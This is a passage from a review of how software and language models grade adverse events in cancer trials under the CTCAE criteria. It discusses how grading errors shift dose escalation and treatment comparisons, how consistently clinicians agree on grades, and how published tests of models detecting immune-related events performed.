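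Choosing the wrong term for an event can rule out the correct grade. In version 6.0 of the National Cancer Institute's criteria, cardiac chest pain has no grade above 3, while a heart attack that leaves the circulation unstable is grade 4. A grader who records that heart attack as chest pain therefore can't assign grade 4. The institute tells staff to record the final diagnosis once they know it. Software that processes each note separately may instead record chest pain from the emergency department's note and a heart attack from the discharge letter, and count one event twice.

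A program can also misgrade laboratory results while seeming to follow the criteria. Dennis and Fawcett point out that the calcium criteria require either ionized calcium or a value corrected for albumin, a protein that carries calcium in the blood. If a programmer uses the ordinary calcium test, a participant with low albumin can appear deficient in calcium when she is not. Version 5.0 also defined "hemoglobin increased" as an "increase" of so many grams, which a programmer could take to mean a rise since baseline. A participant who went from 12 to 14 after a transfusion would then be graded as having an adverse event. Version 6.0 makes clear that the increase is above the upper limit of normal.

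Using the wrong version of the CTCAE produces the same error in every participant whose result lies between the old and new thresholds. Version 5.0 set grade 4 for platelets at below 25,000, according to *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events v5.0 for hematological adverse events*, but version 6.0 sets it at below 10,000. *ctcae_v5_grading*, a function for the programming language R, applies only the version 5.0 thresholds. A hospital may still need such a function, because older studies will not convert to the new version, as SWOG's *CTCAE V6 Q & A* (2025) confirms, but a programmer could copy it into a newer trial. A program written for version 6.0 before January 2026 may also contain uncorrected text, because the institute issued corrections that month.

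### Why undergrading and overgrading have unequal costs

If software undergrades an event, the participant may stay on a dose that is harming her. Colitis that would have settled after a pause in treatment can progress until the bowel perforates. The low grade also makes the dose look tolerable, so later participants may receive it too. Overgrading can deprive a participant of a drug that is working, but this is often easier to reverse than a perforated bowel, because the investigator can check the record, correct the grade and restart treatment.

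How much harm an error does also depends on where it falls on the scale. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* notes that cancer trials generally define a dose-limiting toxicity as any event of grade 3 or higher, or one that forces a dose reduction or discontinuation, in the first month or two of treatment. An error between grades 2 and 3 can therefore change the dose for every later participant, while an error between grades 1 and 2 usually can't. A test that counts every one-grade error equally will not reveal this difference. Errors at low grades still matter to participants. Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, give the example of mild diarrhea that lasts several weeks, which may be harder to live with than a more severe bout that ends within days.

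Overgrading harms a trial mainly through the number of unnecessary reports it produces. Thompson and colleagues, who held focus groups with 23 staff at UK academic trials units, warn that excessive reports can hide important safety signals, and that the extra work may keep poorly funded trials from finishing. Trials produced too many reports even before automation. The FDA clarified its rules in 2011 to reduce unnecessary reports, but the workload hardly fell, largely because sponsors feared the consequences of misjudging what caused an event. Software that tends to grade events too high would add to the excess.

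A designer who wants fewer missed events usually has to accept more false flags. Suppose a trial has 1,000 adverse events, 40 of them severe. At a strict setting, the software finds 30 of the severe events and raises 50 false flags. At a cautious setting, it finds 38 and raises 300. The cautious setting finds eight more severe events but raises 250 more false flags. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each flag, that is about five hours of work for each extra event found. Many teams would accept the extra work if the events could be fatal. But the calculation assumes that the clinician checks the 300th false flag as carefully as the first, and tired reviewers may not.

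CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by an international council of medical science organisations, likewise argues that the amount of checking should depend on what an error could do. It contrasts missing a duplicate report in a very large database, which has little or no effect on patients, with discovering late that a very widely used drug causes a very serious harm. By the same reasoning, a team could tolerate more errors in a table of mild headaches than in the events used to decide the next dose.

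### How missed toxicities change the dose

A few missed events can matter a lot in the common 3+3 design, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a book chapter from a 1972 course in Brussels. The sponsor raises the dose if none of the first three participants has a dose-limiting toxicity, or if one has but none of the next three does. Otherwise, the dose below becomes the recommended one.

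A dose at which 33% of participants have a dose-limiting toxicity is too high for the design, which aims for a rate of about 20% according to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*. If software misses one in five of these toxicities and nobody catches the errors, the recorded rate is 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.264. This miss rate and the other error rates in the calculations below are illustrative.

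| Step | No misses (rate 0.33) | One in five missed (rate 0.264) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded toxicity in the first three | 0.67³ = 0.30 | 0.736³ = 0.40 |
| Exactly one in the first three | 3 × 0.33 × 0.67² = 0.44 | 3 × 0.264 × 0.736² = 0.43 |
| Exactly one in the first three, then none in the next three | 0.44 × 0.30 = 0.13 | 0.43 × 0.40 = 0.17 |
| Sponsor raises the dose (first row plus third) | 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.43 | 0.40 + 0.17 = 0.57 |

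The misses raise the chance of passing an overly toxic dose from 43% to 57%. If a reviewer caught half of them, leaving a miss rate of one in ten, the chance would be 50%.

The 43% comes from the design itself, which uses too few participants to provide much information. *AplusB*, which describes a web tool for studying these designs, calculates that zero toxicities in three participants is compatible with a true rate as high as 71%, and that one in six is compatible with any rate from 0.4% to 64% (95% confidence intervals). The rule is much more reliable when the true rate is very low or very high. In *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, a thyroid cancer trial that used the 3+3 design, the chance of escalation was over 95% for a toxicity rate of 5% and under 5% for a rate of 70%. Software errors matter most between those extremes, where one event often decides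 the outcome.

The effect also builds up over several doses. One example in *AplusB* has four doses with true toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. Without grading errors, the design recommends one of the two most toxic doses 38% of the time. If software misses one toxicity in five, this rises to 52%, and the chance of recommending the most toxic dose rises from 3% to 10%.

Fairly accurate software can still miss many dose-limiting toxicities when an event has to meet several conditions to count as one. In *Phase I Trial of Lithium and Tretinoin*, a leukemia trial, a dose-limiting toxicity had to be grade 3 or 4, affect something other than the blood, be due to one of the two drugs and occur in the first cycle of treatment. If software is right 95% of the time on each of these four conditions, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right for 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the true dose-limiting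 toxicities and misses the other 19%.

The date and the cause of an event can matter as much as its grade. *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* examined 127 patients with 17 dose-limiting toxicities, 10 in the first cycle and 7 in later ones. If software gives a first-cycle event the date of a later note, the event may not count. In trials of drug combinations, the cause can determine which drug's dose changes. *Design of a Phase I Drug Combination Study with Adaptive Allocation* describes a lymphoma trial in which the next dose combination depends partly on which drug caused a toxicity. If the software attributes the toxicity to the wrong drug, the next participants could get a lower dose of the harmless drug and the same dose of the harmful one.

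Errors in the other direction make trials reject safe doses more often. A dose with a true toxicity rate of 10% passes the 3+3 rule 91% of the time. Suppose the software wrongly records a dose-limiting toxicity for one in ten participants who had none. The recorded rate becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19, and the dose passes only 73% of the time. Later trials may then use a dose that is too low to work well. The error could go unnoticed for a long time, since a sponsor has little reason to retest a dose that seemed too toxic.

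These calculations probably overstate the danger in a well-run early trial, where clinicians know each of the few participants and would hear about most severe events without the software. They could also understate it, because the software may miss some kinds of event more often than its average miss rate suggests. If the new drug mainly causes a harm that the software detects only half the time, the dose with a 33% toxicity rate passes 78% of the time.

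### Errors that differ between treatment groups

A reviewer who checks one grade at a time can't tell whether the software makes more mistakes in one treatment group than in the other. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from one text to the next, from systematic errors, which are consistently in one direction. A comparison of two treatments depends most on whether the errors are in the same direction, and equally frequent, in both groups.

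This hypothetical trial has 100 participants in each group. Severe events actually occur in 30 people on the new drug and 20 in the control group.

| Software's errors | New drug | Control | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Misses 20% of events in both groups | 24 | 16 | 8 | 1.50 |
| Misses 20%, and flags 10% of people without an event, in both groups | 31 | 24 | 7 | 1.29 |
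| Misses 40% on the new drug and 10% in the control group | 18 | 18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Misses 10% on the new drug and 40% in the control group | 27 | 12 | 15 | 2.25 |

Equal errors make the difference smaller, but the new drug still looks more harmful. Unequal errors can remove the difference, or make severe events look more than twice as common on the new drug as in the control group, when the true ratio is 1.5. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The software in the fourth row gives a more misleading result than the software in the third, even though it is wrong about only 14 of the 200 participants rather than 25.

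Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found the same pattern in a simulation of 10,000 patients who took either a new antibiotic or an older drug. The new antibiotic multiplied the odds of an adverse event by 2.7. Labels from an annotator that was wrong at random 15% of the time lowered the estimate to about 1.9. A second annotator was almost 94% accurate but missed 25% of the events on the new drug and only 1% of those on the older one, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. A third was equally accurate but missed mostly events on the older drug, which raised the estimate to 4.2.

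Errors that are equally common in every treatment group usually make a treatment's effect look smaller, so statisticians often worry about them less. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes this effect in trials that classify each participant as having responded or not. Underestimating a drug's benefits is a cautious mistake, but underestimating its harms makes the drug look safer than it is. *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes* found that misclassified outcomes made a harmful treatment look less harmful in simulated trials for patients with acute brain injury.

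Small errors may not change a trial's result if they are equal across treatment groups. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* compared one trained assessor's disability scores in a stroke trial with a committee's. The assessor's score was too high for 7.2% of patients and too low for 3.4%. Scores were more often too high than too low in both treatment groups, and the estimated treatment effect did not change.

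Software's errors could differ between treatment arms even if it is never given the treatment assignment, because the notes often reveal which treatment a patient received. A model that finds "immunotherapy" in a note may be more likely to label loose stools as colitis. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* warns that knowledge of a patient's symptoms and history may also influence a local human assessor. Outside medicine, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that context and cues of prestige systematically shifted language models' labels.

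A wrong guess about the treatment does not necessarily bias the comparison. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee*, which concerns decisions about causes of death in a prostate screening trial, explains that reviewers' guesses about patients' groups are unlikely to cause unequal errors if they are unrelated to the true groups. Guesses based on clinical notes would often be right. Removing the drug's name would help, but an infusion record or a typical side effect can still reveal the treatment.

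Even when the notes give no hint of the treatment, software can miss more events in one group because its participants have fewer notes. Suppose software detects an event in 80% of the notes that mention it. Participants on an infusion visit the hospital more often than those on tablets, so each of their events appears in two notes rather than one. If the errors are independent, the software finds 96% of events in the infusion group (1 − 0.2²) and 80% in the tablet group. With 20 events in each group, it would report about 19 and 16, and the infusion would wrongly look more harmful.

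Enlarging a trial does not remove systematic error, which would remain even in an infinitely large study, according to the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency. Checking only the events that the software flagged does not reveal the ones it missed. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to identify remote jobs among LinkedIn postings. The flagged jobs passed a precision check, but the model had missed better-paid remote jobs, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Similarly, software could miss the most severe events in one group of a trial, and a reviewer could discover this only by also sampling unflagged records.

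### Sites, languages and patient groups

Hospitals write notes differently, so the same software can have different error rates at two sites in one trial. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, report that detection of some events depended on whether the text came from oncology or pharmacy notes. They also warn that models trained on notes in one language, with one site's templates and abbreviations, may do worse elsewhere.

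Suppose two hospitals each have 20 severe events, and the software finds 90% at the first and 60% at the second, where staff write in another language. The sponsor would see 18 events at the first and 12 at the second. It might investigate the first hospital for poor care, although the difference arises because the software misses more events at the second. In a randomised trial, the comparison between treatments would suffer less, because each hospital usually has participants in both groups. A dose-escalation trial lacks that protection, so if the second hospital treats most of the participants at the highest dose, the missed events will make that dose look safer.

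Results can also mislead when grading is less accurate for some groups of patients. A participant who speaks through an interpreter may have shorter notes that mention fewer symptoms, so software would find fewer of her adverse events. The drug could then appear well tolerated among patients like her. Applying the same rules to everyone can also treat groups unequally, as the version 5.0 neutrophil thresholds did for people with the Duffy null variant.

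### Drift

Software can also become less accurate during a trial, a problem that CIOMS warns about and engineers call drift. A hospital might introduce a new note template, or the trial might begin to enrol sicker patients whose records are harder to interpret. The supplier might also replace the model, which is a more abrupt change. In each case, early and late grades are no longer comparable.

Two models with similar test scores can produce different trial results. Yang and Wang had eight language models score pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human scorers did not give the largest estimate. A sponsor that switches models halfway through a trial could therefore change the result even if the new model is no less accurate on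 average.

Dose-escalation trials are especially vulnerable to a change of model, because they enrol one dose group after another. Suppose the true toxicity rate is 20% at the second dose and 33% at the third. The software finds 95% of toxicities in the second group, but it is updated before the third group starts and then finds only 60%. The expected recorded rates are 19% and 20%, so the higher dose appears to add almost no toxicity. An update usually does less damage in a randomised trial, because it affects both treatment groups at once, unless one drug causes its harms later than the other. The new model would then assess most of the late harms, and the ones it missed would make that drug look safer.

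## How consistently people grade adverse events

Developers train grading software on grades that clinicians assigned, then evaluate it against other clinician-assigned grades. Both steps assume that another clinician would have given similar grades. Few researchers have tested this assumption for CTCAE. Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*, searched the literature up to March 2017 and found only one study that specifically measured agreement between clinicians.

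### Two clinicians, one patient

At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, two clinicians routinely saw each chemotherapy patient on the same day, and each filled in a CTCAE checklist without seeing the other's. *Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (Atkinson, Li and colleagues, 2011) compared the two checklists for 393 patients. The visits were 68 minutes apart on average, so symptoms had little time to change. The clinicians didn't know that anyone would compare their grades.

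Wintner and colleagues ran a larger study in 11 hospitals in ten countries. Two clinicians independently graded 17 symptoms in each of 1,013 patients. For a random half of the patients, the clinicians could also see the patient's own answers to a symptom questionnaire.

Both studies used the intraclass correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The last two columns cover patients whose answers the clinicians could not see. The final column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out patients in whom both clinicians found no symptom worth grading.

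| Symptom | New York, coefficient | Ten countries, coefficient | Ten countries, with patients' answers | Same grade, all patients | Same grade, if either clinician graded the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 79% | 48% |
| Diarrhea | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 84% | 42% |
| Breathlessness | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 74% | 42% |
| Fatigue | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 60% | 57% |
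| Nausea | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 79% | 49% |
| Nerve damage | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 71% | 51% |
| Vomiting | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 88% | 42% |
| Pain | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 69% | 59% |
| Loss of appetite | – | 0.66 | 0.75 | 70% | 42% |
| Insomnia | – | 0.61 | 0.70 | 65% | 43% |
| Itching | – | 0.69 | 0.78 | 85% | 44% |
| Rash | – | 0.68 | 0.73 | 86% | 45% |
| Anxiety | – | 0.58 | 0.69 | 60% | 45% |
| Depression | – | 0.52 | 0.65 | 62% | 33% |
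| Irritability | – | 0.55 | 0.71 | 64% | 44% |
| Poor concentration | – | 0.48 | 0.64 | 69% | 37% |
| Poor memory | – | 0.47 | 0.64 | 72% | 37% |

The newer coefficients measure the reliability of two clinicians' average grade, which is always higher than the reliability of one clinician's grade. Under the standard conversion to a single clinician, the coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.42 for fatigue and from 0.76 to 0.61 for diarrhea. The New York paper does not specify whether its figures are for single clinicians, but if they are, agreement has not improved overall.

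The percentages for all patients also overstate how consistently clinicians grade symptoms, because most patients did not have most of the symptoms. For vomiting, the clinicians gave the same grade 88% of the time, but a program that always answered "no vomiting" would have agreed with both of them on 80% of the patients. When at least one clinician recorded vomiting, the two gave the same grade only 42% of the time. The equivalent figures in New York ranged from 15% for vomiting to 43% for fatigue. For constipation, 18% of those pairs of grades were two grades apart, which is enough to change a patient's treatment. Grades were no more consistent for the 99 New York patients in treatment trials than for the others.

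Seeing the patient's answers raised the agreement coefficient for 13 of the 17 symptoms, most for poor memory. Clinicians gave the same memory grade 73% of the time, compared with 72% before. But when at least one of the two clinicians recorded a memory problem, agreement rose from 37% to 50%. The coefficient did not rise for diarrhea. Wintner and colleagues suggest that this was because its criteria were already fairly objective and clinicians differed in how they used the extra information.

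### Grading from the record

Software usually works from the patient's record alone, so it is fairer to compare it with people who do the same. Fairchild, Tanksley and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-Rater Reliability in Toxicity Identification*, had two reviewers grade 100 notes from weekly visits during radiotherapy. Wintner and colleagues report the study's kappa as 0.65 to 0.71.

Agreement is often worse for immune-related adverse events, the harms of cancer immunotherapy that software developers have studied most. *Variation in the Assessment of Immune-Related Adverse Event Occurrence, Grade, and Timing* (Hsiehchen, Watters and colleagues, 2019) examined eight common types. Kappa for whether an event had occurred was between 0.37 and 0.64, except for underactive thyroid, where it was 0.8. Reviewers' dates for the start of an event differed by 5 to 188 days. But they agreed on the day immunotherapy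 began in 98% of cases, so they could evidently find facts in the record and mostly differed in how they interpreted them.

In *Phenotyping Hepatic Immune-Related Adverse Events*, two clinicians agreed on whether a patient had an immune-related event in 44 of 63 cases, or 70% (kappa 0.43). They then compared details for 19 patients, and agreed on the type of event in 18 but on the grade in only 9. The sample was chosen to include many patients who were hard for an algorithm to classify, so agreement on ordinary records may be higher.

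Disagreements of a single grade can reverse the apparent result of a trial. Ueno, Zenda and colleagues (2018), in *The post hoc analysis comparing the severity grades of chemoradiotherapy-induced oral mucositis*, reanalysed a trial of rebamipide, a mouthwash meant to prevent mouth sores during cancer treatment. Local investigators examined 94 patients, filled in a standard sheet and graded the sores. Four central experts then regraded the sores from the sheets. The two sets of grades differed for 34% of patients (kappa 0.49), and all but one of these differences were of a single grade.

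| Share of patients with severe sores (grade 3 or higher) | Placebo | 2% rebamipide | 4% rebamipide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central experts | 39% | 29% | 25% |
| Local investigators | 32% | 39% | 44% |

The mouthwash seemed to help when judged by the experts' grades but to do harm when judged by the investigators'. Neither difference from placebo was statistically significant, so the trial does not show which result was right. In the most common disagreement, an expert gave the sores grade 2 and an investigator gave them grade 3, the lowest grade that counts as severe.

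### What patients report themselves

Patients often report more symptoms than clinicians record, and rate them as more severe. In *Adverse events of targeted therapies reported by patients with cancer*, 144 patients reported 570 adverse events and their nurses reported 367. On a scale from 0 to 4, patients rated their weakness at 2.28 on average, and nurses rated it at 0.93.

Clinicians and patients disagree most about symptoms that only the patient can observe. *The Japanese version of the National Cancer Institute's patient-reported outcomes version* reports that 90% of patients agreed when the clinician had recorded no vomiting, but only 39% agreed when the clinician had recorded no anxiety.

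Atkinson and colleagues list several possible reasons why clinicians and patients grade symptoms differently. Clinicians have little time to ask about symptoms, may compare a patient with others who are much sicker, and may record a lower grade to justify continuing the treatment. Patients may play down symptoms to please the doctor or to stay in a trial. Discussing symptoms together doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. In *The Effect of Collaborative Reviews of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes*, 181 patients and their doctors did so, and agreement was still low (kappa = 0.24).

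The National Cancer Institute has developed a patient-reported version of its criteria, PRO-CTCAE. According to *Application of a Bayesian graded response model to characterize areas of disagreement*, PRO-CTCAE has 124 questions covering 78 symptoms. Depending on the symptom, patients report how often it occurred, how severe it was and how much it interfered with daily life.

PRO-CTCAE answers differ from CTCAE grades. On PRO-CTCAE, the woman with colitis would report how often she had loose stools, and she might answer "frequently". A grader couldn't tell from that whether she had four extra stools a day or seven, the thresholds for grades 2 and 3 of diarrhea. A patient can also have "very severe" nausea, the top PRO-CTCAE answer, without the danger to life that grade 4 requires. A clinician's grade may depend on whether the patient needs treatment, which the patient may not know.

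Patients' severity ratings also depend on which questionnaire they use. In *A study demonstrating users' preference for the adapted-REQUITE patient-reported outcome questionnaire*, lung cancer patients rated six symptoms on both PRO-CTCAE and the adapted-REQUITE questionnaire. About 9% of the PRO-CTCAE ratings were grade 3 or 4, compared with 2% of the adapted-REQUITE ratings.

Patients' answers are also an imperfect reference standard. In the Japanese study, the average coefficient between answers on two consecutive days was only 0.63. In *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, 29 of 122 patients never completed a questionnaire. Some studies also compare questions that only loosely match. *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity in early-stage breast cancer*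 compared clinicians' grades for mucositis, an inflammation of the mouth lining, with patients' answers about dry mouth. Part of the disagreement in such studies may arise because clinicians and patients are rating different problems.

### Impossible grades in published trials

Two reviews from 2016 found that published trials often misused version 3 of the CTCAE (2003). In *Use and misuse of common terminology criteria for adverse events*, Zhang, Liang and Tannock (2016) checked the safety tables of 166 large randomised trials and found grades that the criteria do not allow in 47% of the publications. The criteria allow no grade above 2 for hair loss, but 19 of the 77 publications that reported it included grade 3 or higher. The lowest grade for febrile neutropenia is 3, but 35 of 91 publications (38%) included cases of grade 1 or 2.

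Zhang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *The use of and adherence to CTCAE v3.0*, scored 104 publications on how closely they followed the criteria, with an average of 4.03 out of 10. The scoring was harsh because half the points were for exact wording, so a table could lose points for using "anemia" instead of "hemoglobin". The larger review considered such mistakes clinically insignificant. The smaller review found impossible grades for febrile neutropenia in 22% of publications, compared with 38% in the larger one, and neither explains the difference. The reviews are not independent, because they share a lead author and cover overlapping years.

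A program could catch all of these impossible grades by checking each grade against a table of those allowed for the term. It could not catch a grade that is allowed but wrong, and neither could the reviewers, because they did not have the patients' records.

More recent work suggests that published grades are still hard to combine. *Predictive Factors for Acute and Late Genitourinary and Gastrointestinal Toxicity*, a review of prostate radiotherapy, counted at least twelve grading scales in the studies it cited. For about a quarter of the studies, the reviewers could not determine which scale was used. A developer who pooled such grades to train software would mix different definitions of "grade 3".

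### What a score against one expert means

Suppose two experts judge whether each of 100 events is severe, and they agree on 70. Software agrees with the first expert on 75. The first expert is wrong about some of the other 25, so not all of these disagreements are software errors.

If the two experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each must be right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. Perfect software would score only about 82% against either of them. The true accuracy of software that scores 75% depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the expert.

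| Software's mistakes | Events it gets wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats all 18 of the expert's mistakes | 18 + 25 = 43 | 57% |
| Its mistakes are independent of the expert's | About 10 | About 90% |
| It repeats none of the expert's mistakes | 25 − 18 = 7 | 93% |

Software trained on this expert's grades is likely to repeat some of the expert's mistakes, which moves it towards the first row, but the score alone cannot show how far. Developers should at least report how well the experts agreed with each other on the same events. A score of 75% is poor if two experts agree on 95% of events, but if they agree on 70%, the software matches the first expert slightly better than the second expert does.

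### Better reference standards

The usual remedy is to have two people grade each record and a third settle their disagreements. In the example, a third expert who is also right 82% of the time would decide the 30 disputed events, and about 91% of the final grades would be right.

Written guides help as well. Thornton and colleagues had clinicians grade symptoms in batches of 100 notes. After each batch, the clinicians compared grades, settled their differences and added the decisions to a guide. Agreement was unexpectedly low at first, partly because the notes did not always show whether a child had received medicines prescribed as needed. A guide can include a rule for such cases, but graders still won't know whether the child received the medicine.

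Salaets, Lacaze-Masmonteil and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, tested training and a scale written for newborns in four neonatal intensive care units. Two observers in each unit first graded events using CTCAE's general definitions and agreed on the grade for 56% of 120 events. After half an hour of training, they used the new scale and agreed on 63% of another 120. The reliability coefficient rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 overall, but it rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for conditions with their own specific criteria.

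None of these remedies removes a bias that the experts share. If both graders make the same mistake, the third never sees the event. In the example this happens about three times in 100, but only because it assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. Salaets and colleagues point out that two coworkers with similar training may agree closely and still differ from people elsewhere. In *Exploring differences in symptomatic adverse events assessment between nurses and physicians*, neither nurses nor physicians gave any of six symptoms a grade above 2, while some patients gave a 4. A third clinician with the same habits would probably have confirmed the lower grades. Showing every grader the same suggestion, from a questionnaire or from software, can also increase agreement without making the grades more accurate.

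### Whether poor agreement favours software

Poor agreement between graders is a good reason to use software when the criteria are explicit and the record contains the facts. The newborn study suggests that specific criteria make human grading more consistent, and a program would apply them the same way at every hospital. In a trial like the rebamipide one, software would at least prevent differences between local graders from affecting the result.

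Clinicians' grading errors are also a reason to distrust software trained on their grades. If most clinicians underrate fatigue, the software will too, however many grades it is trained on. A trial with many clinicians would at least include some who ask about fatigue carefully, but a single program would underrate it for every patient. Testing the software against clinicians' grades would not reveal this problem, so developers should also compare its grades with patients' own reports for symptoms such as fatigue and anxiety.

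## What tests on past records show

Before anyone relies on grading software, developers usually test it on old records that experts have labelled. These tests are cheap and put no patient at risk, so they supply most of the evidence on automated grading.

A test score applies only to the task the software performed. For the woman with colitis, detection means finding colitis in her notes, and grading means assigning it grade 2. Deciding seriousness means recognising that her hospital stay meets the regulatory criterion, and deciding cause means linking the colitis to the immunotherapy. Zitu and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of language models in oncology and found that most tested detection and fewer tested grading.

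### Detecting immune-related events

Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of detection, reported in *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events*. They used an open model, Mistral OpenOrca, to search the records of 7,555 admissions to a Boston hospital for four severe events. According to the summary by Zitu and colleagues, the model found 94.7% of the true cases and did not flag 93.7% of the admissions without one. Only 15.2% of its flags were correct, because the events were rare. These figures imply that about 12 in every 1,000 admissions involved a given event. The model would find 11 of those 12 and wrongly flag 62 of the other 988.

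In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many more kinds of event and included data from clinical trials. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a single prompt with no worked examples. The prompt listed events and asked, yes or no, whether the patient had experienced each one because of immunotherapy. It also included synonyms, such as "neurotox" for neuropathy, which had improved the answers in a pilot on 30 patients. The team combined the answers from all of a patient's notes and compared them with the events clinicians had identified.

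| Records | Patients | Notes per patient | Sensitivity, single events | Precision, single events | F1, organ groups (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt hospital records | 100 | 264 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital records | 70 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Seven Roche trials | 272 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The F1 scores of 56%, 66% and 62% in Vanderbilt Health's news release are for identifying the right organ group, although the release presents them as scores for detecting immune-related events. Organ groups are easier to identify than single events. A model that flagged pleuritis in a patient with pneumonitis, for example, was counted as correct because both affect the lungs and chest. For single events at Vanderbilt, F1 was only 46% to 48%, depending on the model. Even the organ-group scores are below the 80% that the release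 gives as a possible minimum for automated decision support, and Bejan agrees that the method is not ready for that use.

The tests on the three sets of records also measured different things. The Vanderbilt patients were a random sample of people who had received immunotherapy, and 42 of the 100 had no immune-related event. Every UCSF patient had been hospitalized for such an event. The Roche records were reports by the sponsor's staff about participants with possible events. Good results on the Roche data therefore show that software can sort events staff have already reported, which is much easier than finding events staff missed.

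At all three sources, about six in ten flags for single events were wrong. Bejan and colleagues reviewed 261 notes with false flags to find out why. In 186 of them (71%), the note did describe the event but gave another cause or none. In 44 (17%), the event was uncertain or hypothetical, or concerned someone other than the patient. In 22 (8%), the model had correctly flagged an event that the human annotators overlooked. The models missed fewer events than they wrongly flagged. Many of the misses came from gaps in the prompt, which did not, for example, list "liver inflammation" as a synonym for hepatitis.

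The 71% matters less when a model is used to detect adverse events in general, because a trial has to record them whatever their cause. A model that flags a fever from an infection as an immune-related event has misidentified the cause, but it may still have found an adverse event. The low precision is therefore mainly evidence that the models have difficulty identifying causes, and they may detect adverse events better than their scores suggest.

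Nonspecific symptoms were the hardest to classify. In a separate test on 667 notes from 20 Vanderbilt patients, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.57 for individual events. It scored 0.98 for myasthenia gravis, a rare muscle disease with a distinctive name, and 0.09 for joint pain. It found every case of joint pain due to immunotherapy, but more than 95% of its joint pain flags were wrong, since people with cancer have joint pain for many reasons.

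Bakouny, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a large language model (LLM) for pan-cancer automated detection...*, came closer to trial conditions by comparing the output of Llama 3.1 with adverse event data that staff had collected on 1,754 patients during 675 trials. Zitu and colleagues report that the model found 98.6% of the patients with pneumonitis but also flagged about 30% of those without it. For an overactive thyroid, it found 74% and flagged about 9% of the others. Some of the apparent false flags could be real events that the trial staff did not record, but the summary does not show how many.

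All of these models are old. GPT-4o, the newest of the three in *irAE-GPT*, came out in May 2024, almost two years before the paper appeared. *LLM-based extraction of immunotherapy toxicities reveals severity-dependent effects on overall survival* (Lu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) compared language models, including GPT-4o, with hospital diagnosis codes. The language models found 95% of patients' immune-related events with a precision of 0.69, while the codes found 57% with a precision of 0.64. The team then used the method to group 8,768 patients by the severity of their events and compare survival, but the abstract doesn't report how accurately the method classified severity.

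*Decoding Complications* tested a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, on complications that staff had typed into the German Stroke Registry. The model had to assign each entry to one or more of 89 categories. On 300 entries set aside for testing, its weighted F1 was 96.5% against the consensus of clinicians. Qwen 3.5, a smaller model run on local computers, scored 90.5%. These results are much better than those in *irAE-GPT*, but the task was easier. The entries were short, staff had already identified them as complications, and the model did not have to judge cause or severity. With 300 entries and 89 categories, the test contained few examples of the rarer complications.

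### From detection to an exact grade

Radiotherapy provides some of the clearest tests of grading. In *Natural language processing to automatically extract the presence and severity of esophagitis* (2023), Chen, Guevara and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical papers, to detect and grade esophagitis (inflammation of the gullet) in people who had radiotherapy for lung cancer. They tested it on 137 notes. Its F1, averaged equally over the categories, was 0.92 for detecting esophagitis, 0.82 for separating grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 and 3, and 0.74 for separating three groups: no esophagitis, grade 1, and grades 2 and 3.

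Zitu and colleagues describe these three scores as results for notes, series of notes and patients. In the original paper, all three are for single notes, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.74 because the tasks require more detail about severity. Even the hardest task did not separate grade 2 from grade 3, the boundary many trials use to define a dose-limiting toxicity. The original team had to combine those grades because it had too few examples of each.

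The reference standard was also fairly weak, because one data scientist labelled 87% of the notes alone. The data scientist and a radiation oncologist did agree on 96% of the notes that both labelled. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (Pijanowski, Mezgueldi and colleagues, 2026), three graders voted on every test report. That study covered tumour progression and two side effects of radiotherapy, lung scarring and rib fractures. The model only classified each side effect as present or absent, so the study did not test severity grading.

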